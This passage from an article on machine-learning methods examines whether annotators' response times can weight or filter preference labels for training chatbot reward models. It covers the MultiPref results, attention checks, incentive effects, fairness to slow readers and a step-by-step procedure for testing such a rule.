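The last row shows the risk of assuming too much. In the noise-free and noisy versions, the researchers converted times into preference strengths with the same formula that had generated the average times. This did slightly better than ranking when every group was equally fast (83.2% against 81.5% in the noise-free version), but far worse when speeds differed between groups.

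Ranking across groups failed for the same reason. The researchers describe its performance as slightly above the baseline, but by their own figures it was 4 to 6 points less accurate than the Bradley–Terry model. None of the simulations included reading times that varied between comparisons.

### The MultiPref test

In the MultiPref dataset, 227 annotators judged 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers. Each pair has four annotations, two from people with a graduate degree in a relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. Annotators gave an overall preference and stated whether it was clear or slight. They also compared the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and gave reasons for their preferences. The recorded time covers all of this work, so it is not strictly a response time.

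The researchers excluded pairs with texts of more than 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words), leaving 9,846. They set aside 2,000 of these for testing and used the rest to train reward models based on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model. To imitate ordinary RLHF data, they trained on one randomly selected annotation per pair. They ignored ties, which made up about 26% of annotations. They repeated the experiment with 30 random seeds, each with its own split into training and test pairs.

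They compared the Bradley–Terry model with four ways of ranking the comparisons:

- **Response time:** They grouped comparisons by annotator and by text length, using eight length ranges. They kept each list to at most two comparisons, because short lists had proved less sensitive to noise.
- **Stated strength:** They ranked an annotator's clear preferences above that person's slight ones.
- **Agreement:** They ranked pairs by how strongly the four annotators leaned the same way, counting a slight preference as half a clear one.
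- **Random order:** They made lists of two in random order, as a control.

One test measured how well the reward models predicted the majority's choice on the held-out pairs. The other used RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models. The researchers chose it because its scores correlate strongly with how well reward models perform in practice.

| Basis of the ranking | RewardBench 2 score | 95% margin | Difference from Bradley–Terry |
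|---|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 | ±1.0 | |
| Random order | 47.7 | ±1.7 | −4.9 |
| Response time | 47.2 | ±2.0 | −5.4 |
| Stated strength | 53.2 | ±1.2 | +0.6 |
| Agreement | 55.6 | ±0.9 | +3.0 |

Ranking by response time did no better than ranking at random, and both did clearly worse than ignoring strength. The gain from stated strength was not statistically significant (p = 0.414).

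On the held-out pairs, ranking by response time predicted 72.4% of the majority's choices, barely more than the 72.2% for ranking in random order. Both did better than the Bradley–Terry model, which predicted 70.9%. But that model reached 74.2% when the researchers stopped training after two passes through the data instead of three, which suggests that the third pass made it overfit. Ranking seems to have reduced this overfitting even when the order was random.

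### Time, stated strength and agreement as signals

The success of ranking by agreement shows that the method can work on real language data if the signal is good enough. Ranking by agreement matched the Bradley–Terry model's final RewardBench 2 score with about 30% fewer pairs, but each pair needed four annotations instead of one, so it took about 2.8 times as many annotations overall. The researchers present agreement as a proof of concept, whereas response times would be recorded with every choice and need no extra annotations.

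The extra annotations don't account for the whole gain. When the researchers gave the agreement scores to the Bradley–Terry model as target probabilities, its RewardBench 2 score rose by only 0.5 points, which was not significant. The ranking method therefore seems to have made better use of the same information. But the method still needed fairly clean data. When the researchers shuffled half of the agreement scores, full-length lists did worse than the Bradley–Terry model, though the shuffling hurt lists of two less.

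Agreement among annotators also differs from the strength of one person's preference. Four annotators may all slightly prefer the same apology, or split evenly over a poem that each feels strongly about. Counting slight preferences as half helps with the apology but not with the poem. Agreement may still be a good guide to which labels to trust.

Stated strength comes closer to the individual's preference, and it carries information. In the small repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants stood by their "much better" choices more often than their "slightly better" ones. But MultiPref offered only two levels, and slight preferences outnumbered clear ones, so a third of the comparisons had no partner of a different strength and trained the model in the ordinary Bradley–Terry way. A finer scale might have produced a larger gain, though the researchers note that people's reports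 of their own preference strength are noisy.

### Extra questions or long texts

The researchers suggest that response times failed because they included the time annotators spent answering the other questions. If those questions took a minute or more, small variations in that time could easily hide a difference of a few seconds in how long annotators took to decide. Someone with a clear preference might also have more reasons to write down, which would make strong preferences look slow.

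Alternatively, the time people take over long texts may be a poor measure of preference strength even without extra questions. Reading adds far more to a response time than choosing does, and the longest pairs in the experiment would take about six minutes to read in full. The researchers calculated several correlations relevant to this possibility.

| Quantities compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
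| Time and text length, within each annotator | +0.47 |
| Time and agreement, across all annotators | −0.05 |
| Time and agreement, within each annotator | −0.08 |
| Time and agreement, within each annotator and length range | −0.05 |
| Text length and agreement, within each annotator | −0.07 |

As expected, people were slightly faster on pairs that produced more agreement, but a correlation of −0.08 is tiny. If time and agreement both followed bell curves, the faster of two comparisons by the same annotator would have more agreement only about 53% of the time. The researchers used agreement as a stand-in for preference strength and did not report how time was related to each annotator's stated preference strength. Time might track a person's own preference better than the group's, so these correlations could understate its link to preference strength.

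Text length may explain part of even this small correlation. Longer texts took more time and produced slightly less agreement, so time and agreement would be correlated even if annotators always decided equally quickly. When the researchers compared only texts of similar length, the correlation shrank from −0.08 to −0.05. Changing the number of length ranges used to group comparisons, from none to 32, made little difference to the reward models. Finer ranges also left more comparisons alone in their groups (42% with 32 ranges), and the method ignores response times for those comparisons.

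These results make it unlikely that a simple correction for length would have made the response times useful, but they don't show that length was the main problem. A correlation of 0.47 means length explains only about a fifth of the variation in time. The rest could come from the extra questions, breaks, skimming, re-reading or deliberation, and we can't separate these using only the total time.

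Other studies give some support to both explanations. In Burleigh's data, where experts made one quick decision at a time, the correlation between time and disagreement was 0.32, much stronger than any in MultiPref. We would expect this if the researchers' explanation were right. But the figure is based on three experts' times for each decision, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the simpler form.

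By contrast, de Langis and colleagues timed only the reading, so extra questions can't explain why they found only a weak link between reading time and disagreement.

An experimenter could separate the explanations by varying both the length of the answers and the number of questions. Some annotators would make only a choice, while others would complete the full MultiPref form, and each group would judge both short and long pairs. If response times predicted preference strength for long answers when annotators made only a choice, the researchers' explanation would be right. If they predicted it only for short answers, with or without the full form, the problem would be the time spent reading. A simpler alternative would be to ask for the overall preference first and record the time of that click separately.

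Later work has not settled the matter, because the 2026 tests by Sun and colleagues and by Echenique and colleagues used real response times, but not from comparisons of texts. Echenique and colleagues note that the standard datasets for aligning language models don't yet include response times, so most existing human feedback datasets can't be used to repeat the MultiPref test.

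## Rules for weighting or discarding labels by response time

A developer who has recorded response times can use them to weight labels in training or to discard some. People have proposed three rules. One gives more weight to slow answers, on the grounds that the annotator probably considered them. Another favours fast answers as signs of a strong preference. The third discards answers that came too fast for the annotator to have read the texts.

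A developer who trusts slow answers might weight each label in proportion to its response time, so that a 13-second choice about the refrozen chicken counts 1.6 times as much as an 8-second one. A developer who trusts fast answers might instead use the weights that Echenique and colleagues derive from the drift-diffusion model, which make the 8-second choice count roughly 100 times as much as the 13-second one.

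### A thousand labels

An invented dataset illustrates the consequences. Suppose every annotator has a boundary of 1, one unit of time lasts 4 seconds, and reading and clicking take 5 seconds. Clear comparisons have a drift of 2, and near-ties have a drift of 0.25. The "better" answer is the one the annotator values more.

| Kind of label | Number | Better answer chosen | Share right | Mean response time |
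|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unread clicks | 100 | 50 | 50% | 2 seconds |
| Clear comparisons | 600 | 589 | 98% | 6.9 seconds |
| Near-ties | 300 | 187 | 62% | 8.9 seconds |

If each group always answers at its mean time, the rules have these results:

| Labels kept | Number | Share right | Near-ties kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 83% | 300 |
| All except the unread clicks | 900 | 86% | 300 |
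| Slowest 300 | 300 | 62% | 300 |
| Fastest 700 | 700 | 91% | 0 |

Favouring fast answers gives the most accurate labels, even though it keeps every click made without reading. The least accurate labels come from favouring slow answers, because this selects the comparisons on which annotators were least sure.

Much of that advantage comes from assuming that each group answers at a single speed. If decision times vary as the drift-diffusion model predicts, the fastest 700 labels include about 468 clear comparisons, 132 near-ties and the 100 clicks. Only 85% of these labels are right, which is slightly worse than removing the clicks alone. The slowest 300 are 78% right, because many clear comparisons happen to take a long time.

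Losing the near-ties is also more harmful than it looks from the percentages. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information that one choice gives about the difference between two scores is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better answer. This is 0.018 for a clear comparison and 0.235 for a near-tie, so a near-tie label gives about 13 times as much information about the difference. A reward model trained only on clear comparisons may learn to reject terrible answers but not to tell a good answer from a slightly better one.

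When annotators click without reading the answers, the reward model underestimates strong preferences. If a tenth of the labels on clear comparisons are random, annotators seem to choose the better answer 93% of the time instead of 98%, and the score difference that fits those choices falls from 4 to about 2.6.

### Accurate labels can still be snap reactions

The 91% figure measures how often annotators chose the answer they valued more at that moment. It doesn't show that they had weighed the reasons, or that they would keep their choice if they knew more.

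Suppose that in 200 of the 600 clear comparisons, annotators strongly preferred a confident but false answer, and would have preferred the other answer if they had checked the facts. The choices and response times would be the same as before, but only about 66% of the labels on clear comparisons would match what the annotators would choose after checking. Among the fastest 700 labels, the share would fall from 91% to 64%. If checking didn't change the annotators' preferences on the near-ties, which they thought about longest, 62% of those labels would still be right.

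An evaluation could hide this problem if the developer removes slow labels from both the training and test data, because the reward model will seem to improve when the test has only become easier. The test data therefore have to include the kinds of comparison that the rule removes from training.

### How researchers set a minimum time

In the invented dataset, a 5-second minimum would remove every unread click and nothing else. Survey researchers have long used such filters to find careless responding, which *More than just noise* defines as failing to read questions or to process them adequately. They rarely see response times separate careless from careful answers so clearly.

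*The effectiveness of warning statements in reducing careless responding* points out that there is no agreed cut-off for response time. One proposal is 2 seconds per question. Bowling, Huang and colleagues (2023) describe an index that counts the questionnaire pages a person answered faster than that.

Researchers can also use the data to set a response-time threshold. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students* compared students' ratings of how anxious and how relaxed they felt, which should move in opposite directions if students are paying attention. When students took 1 second or less per question, this negative correlation nearly disappeared (−0.04). The typical time was 3.9 seconds per question, and only 44 of 33,626 completed questionnaires (0.13%) were that fast. A filter this strict discards very little data, but it can catch only the most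 blatant carelessness.

Neither threshold suits chatbot answers, which vary greatly in length, so a developer could instead set a minimum number of seconds per word. At a very fast 500 words per minute, a question and two answers totalling 238 words take 29 seconds to read. Using the average speed of 238 words per minute would raise the minimum to a minute and reject many attentive people who read faster than average.

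Even a 29-second cutoff is too strict if an annotator can properly reject an answer after reading one sentence. In de Langis and colleagues' experiment, annotators who agreed with each other had read only 58% of the words on average. A developer could therefore use the students' method: include some pairs with a known answer, sort the responses by seconds per word, and look for the value below which annotators do no better than chance.

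### How many careless answers the clock catches

*Careless responding detection revisited* (Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues, 2024) tested response time in experiments where the researchers knew who had been careless. They asked some people to answer 60 personality questions carefully and others to answer all of them, or only the last third, without effort. They then compared the average time per question with direct checks, which were either absurd statements such as "I have never brushed my teeth" or instructions to select a particular answer.

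The table gives the chance that each measure ranks a randomly chosen careless questionnaire as more suspicious than a randomly chosen careful one. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Participants and direct check | Time, all careless | Direct check, all careless | Time, last third careless | Direct check, last third careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscripts, 3 absurd statements | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
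| Conscripts with other questions, 3 absurd statements | 0.85 | 0.83 | No better than chance | 0.62 |
| Online workers, 8 absurd statements | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Online workers, 8 instructed answers | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Response time was a good way to find people who were careless throughout but a poor way to find those who stopped trying towards the end, partly because the times were averaged. Someone who spends 4 seconds on each of the first 40 questions and 2 seconds on each of the last 20 averages 3.3 seconds, only 17% less than someone who takes 4 seconds throughout. Many careful people are that much faster than others. An annotator who tires halfway through a session would be just as hard to spot from an average. Goldammer and colleagues advise caution with averages of raw times, and suggest timing each question separately, limiting extreme values and standardising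 times within each person.

The experiments may also overstate how well response time detects carelessness, because researchers told the careless participants to finish as quickly as possible. People who are careless for other reasons may not hurry. In a dissertation on forced-choice questionnaires, Kupffer compared people instructed to respond carelessly with people who answered normally. The two groups differed significantly on every index of carelessness except completion time. Participants who felt tired or unsure commonly reported reading superficially or copying the order in which the options appeared.

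A cut-off that catches more careless people also wrongly flags more careful ones. Goldammer and colleagues combined response time with two measures of how repetitive a person's answers were. In three experiments, a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of careful questionnaires caught between 63% and 83% of the fully careless ones. When the cut-off wrongly flagged only 1%, it caught between 42% and 70%.

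Suppose 100 of 1,000 annotators are careless throughout, and a developer uses the 5% cut-off with the lowest of those success rates. The developer removes 63 careless annotators and 45 careful ones. If only 50 are careless, the developer removes about 32 of them and 48 careful ones, so most of those removed are careful. Excluding people by speed can also bias the remaining sample, as it did in the cooperation experiments when researchers left out those who missed the deadline.

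### Questions with a known answer

Developers can test annotators' attention without response times by mixing in comparisons with known answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that these questions should have near-certain answers and look like the rest of the work. They suggest selecting comparisons that an existing reward model judges with high confidence, then having human experts check them.

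They tested this with 90 online workers, who each judged which of two chatbot answers was safer in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were checks, and workers who got both right received a bonus worth half their basic pay. For 45 workers, the checks were ordinary-looking comparisons with a clear answer. The other 45 saw the same two comparisons with an added instruction to select a particular answer.

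| Type of check | Accuracy on other questions if passed | Accuracy on other questions if failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking comparison | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking checks separated better and worse workers by a wider margin, but the evidence is weak. Each worker answered only seven other questions, so each question was worth 14 percentage points, and the two margins differ by less than a third of a question per worker. The result shows how well the checks identify careful workers, but not whether they make anyone more careful.

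Two checks are too few to judge an individual annotator, because someone clicking at random passes both a quarter of the time. With ten checks and a pass mark of eight, a random clicker passes about 5% of the time, while someone who gets 98% of checks right almost always passes. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a few tens of checks or up to a hundred, partly because annotators can exploit a small set more easily.

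Known-answer questions are better at revealing inattention than haste, because snap reactions can be accurate enough to pass clear checks but less reliable on harder comparisons. If the checks are clear enough to have a drift of 4, a hasty annotator with a boundary of 0.5 gets 98% of them right. On comparisons with a drift of 0.5, the same annotator chooses the better answer 62% of the time, while one with a boundary of 1 does so 73% of the time.

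### Checking annotators against themselves

Many comparisons have no known answer, so a developer might ask an expert to review a sample of each annotator's labels. Disagreement with the expert is weak evidence of carelessness when reasonable people differ. Liu, Wang and colleagues (*How Humans Help LLMs*, 2025) calculated how many labels a developer would need to inspect to tell a fully careful annotator from one who guesses on some comparisons. Even in the best case, three of the four datasets they studied required 100 to 500 labels per annotator. They point out that a company able to pay experts to check that many labels could have hired those experts to do the annotation.

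They propose showing annotators some comparisons twice instead. In their model, an annotator takes care over a share η of comparisons and guesses on the rest. A careful annotator also has a probability δ of answering at random on the repeat. The chance of giving the same answer twice is then:

P(same answer) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

With δ = 0.1, a fully careful annotator repeats 95% of choices, and one who is careful on 80% of comparisons repeats 86%. About 110 repeated comparisons would be enough to tell them apart, with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other.

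However, real annotators may be much less consistent. In the small three-day test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated their earlier choice 68% of the time. If they were all fully careful, δ was 0.64. An annotator who guessed on a fifth of comparisons would then repeat 64% of choices instead of 68%, and a developer would need about 1,900 repeats to detect the difference.

The model also treats δ as the same for every comparison, whereas the drift-diffusion model predicts that even a careful annotator will repeat only 53% of choices on the near-ties in the invented dataset. Repeated comparisons therefore check attention best when one answer is fairly clearly better. Swapping the left and right answers the second time also exposes anyone who always clicks on the same side.

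Researchers often combine several checks. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of 972 judgments (16%) because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. When filters remove this many judgments, it matters whether those judgments were really careless.

### Annotators respond to the rules

When pay depends on a test, annotators have a reason to do just enough to pass it. Liu, Cai and colleagues show that if the pass mark is fixed, adding more checks can lower effort towards the level needed to pass, because careful annotators become almost certain to pass and can put in less effort.

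Suppose an annotator gets 98% of known-answer questions right when paying attention, and earns a bonus for getting at least 80 of 100 right. This person can click at random on a quarter of all comparisons and still earn the bonus more than 95% of the time. Raising the pass mark close to 98 would deny the bonus to many careful annotators by bad luck.

Paying in proportion to the score avoids the sudden drop at the pass mark. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare both schemes with an ideal in which the company can see exactly how careful each annotator is. With n checks, the shortfall from that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n under proportional pay, but only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a single bonus. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the shortfall to about 25% of its original size under proportional pay and about 44% under a single bonus. However, Liu, Cai and colleagues note that proportional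 pay gives the company less control over exactly how much effort annotators put in.

Response time is easier to fake than a correct answer. If a company rewards slow work, an annotator can choose after 5 seconds, look at a phone for a minute and then click. The label is no better considered, and the recorded time doesn't show how long the annotator spent deciding. Publishing a minimum time encourages people who don't read the material to do the same.

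Rewarding speed is no safer. Under Echenique and colleagues' weights, an annotator who wanted to influence a chatbot's political views could gain almost eight times as much influence by clicking after 6 seconds instead of 8. Keeping the rule secret may not prevent this, because annotators who notice that some people lose work may guess the reason. It is safer to base decisions about pay on known-answer questions instead of response times.

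### Who loses from a timing rule

Timing rules can discard people's opinions because they read quickly. The professional reader in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* had a median time of 108 seconds, so a 2-minute minimum would have discarded at least half of that reader's judgments. Timing rules can also discard the judgments of experts who recognise an error at once.

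Rules that favour fast answers penalise people who read slowly, including many who work in a second language. If a fifth of annotators read at 175 words per minute and the rest at 238, the slower readers need about 22 seconds more to read a 238-word comparison. If a developer then drops the slowest fifth of labels, nearly all the discarded labels could come from the slower readers, even if their preferences were strong.

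This problem can come from the sample a developer uses to define a normal response time. *Beyond Labels* (2026) modelled how long annotators take to select and rank words, using participants in the United Kingdom and the United States who had a degree and listed English as their primary language. These restrictions make sense for measuring a particular task with proficient readers, but a developer who applied the resulting times to a worldwide workforce would mistake language differences for differences in preference or care.

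Comparing annotators only with their own usual speed doesn't help when speed depends on the subject. A food-safety inspector may be quick on questions about chicken and slow on poetry, while someone reading in a second language may slow down only for medical terms. A developer can check for this by also comparing each person's times within each subject, but that takes many more responses per person.

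Correcting for individual speed also reduces annotators' privacy, because the developer must know which responses came from the same person. Months of timings could reveal when someone takes breaks, struggles with the language or works more slowly because of illness. Echenique and colleagues' method for anonymous annotators avoids keeping such records but can't correct for personal differences in caution or speed. A compromise is to tell annotators about the timing, rank each person's response times against each other soon after collection, and keep only the ranks.

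### A procedure for testing a timing rule

A developer can find out whether response times are useful for a particular task before letting them affect training.

1. **Log the choice separately.** Ask for the overall preference before any other question, and record the time of that click, the length of each text and any switch to another tab.
2. **Plan the checks in advance.** Scatter known-answer comparisons through the work, and choose a random sample of ordinary comparisons to repeat several days later with the two sides reversed. Decide how to calculate the weights before looking at the repeats.
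3. **Remove only implausible times.** Set a minimum number of seconds per word at the point where accuracy on the known-answer comparisons falls to chance, and count how many labels the minimum removes from each group of annotators.
4. **Standardise the rest.** Limit extreme times, as Burleigh did, and then compare each response only with the same annotator's responses to texts of similar length.
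5. **Test the times against the repeats.** Check whether fast or slow choices last better, including among comparisons that are about equally close. If 80% of choices in one half last and 70% in the other, about 290 repeats in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
6. **Compare with shuffled times.** Train one reward model with the real weights, one with equal weights, and one with times shuffled among the same annotator's comparisons of similar length. Repeat this with several random seeds. Real times should beat both alternatives, which they failed to do when *ResponseRank* used them on MultiPref.
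7. **Test on later judgments.** Score all three reward models on repeat judgments that played no part in choosing the weights, made after annotators have had time to think and access to relevant facts. Report the results separately for near-ties, subjects and groups of annotators.

If the real times fail at step 5, 6 or 7, the developer should give all the remaining labels equal weight. If they pass all three, the weighting is justified only for that task, interface and group of annotators. The developer should repeat the test whenever one of these changes or annotators learn that their speed matters.
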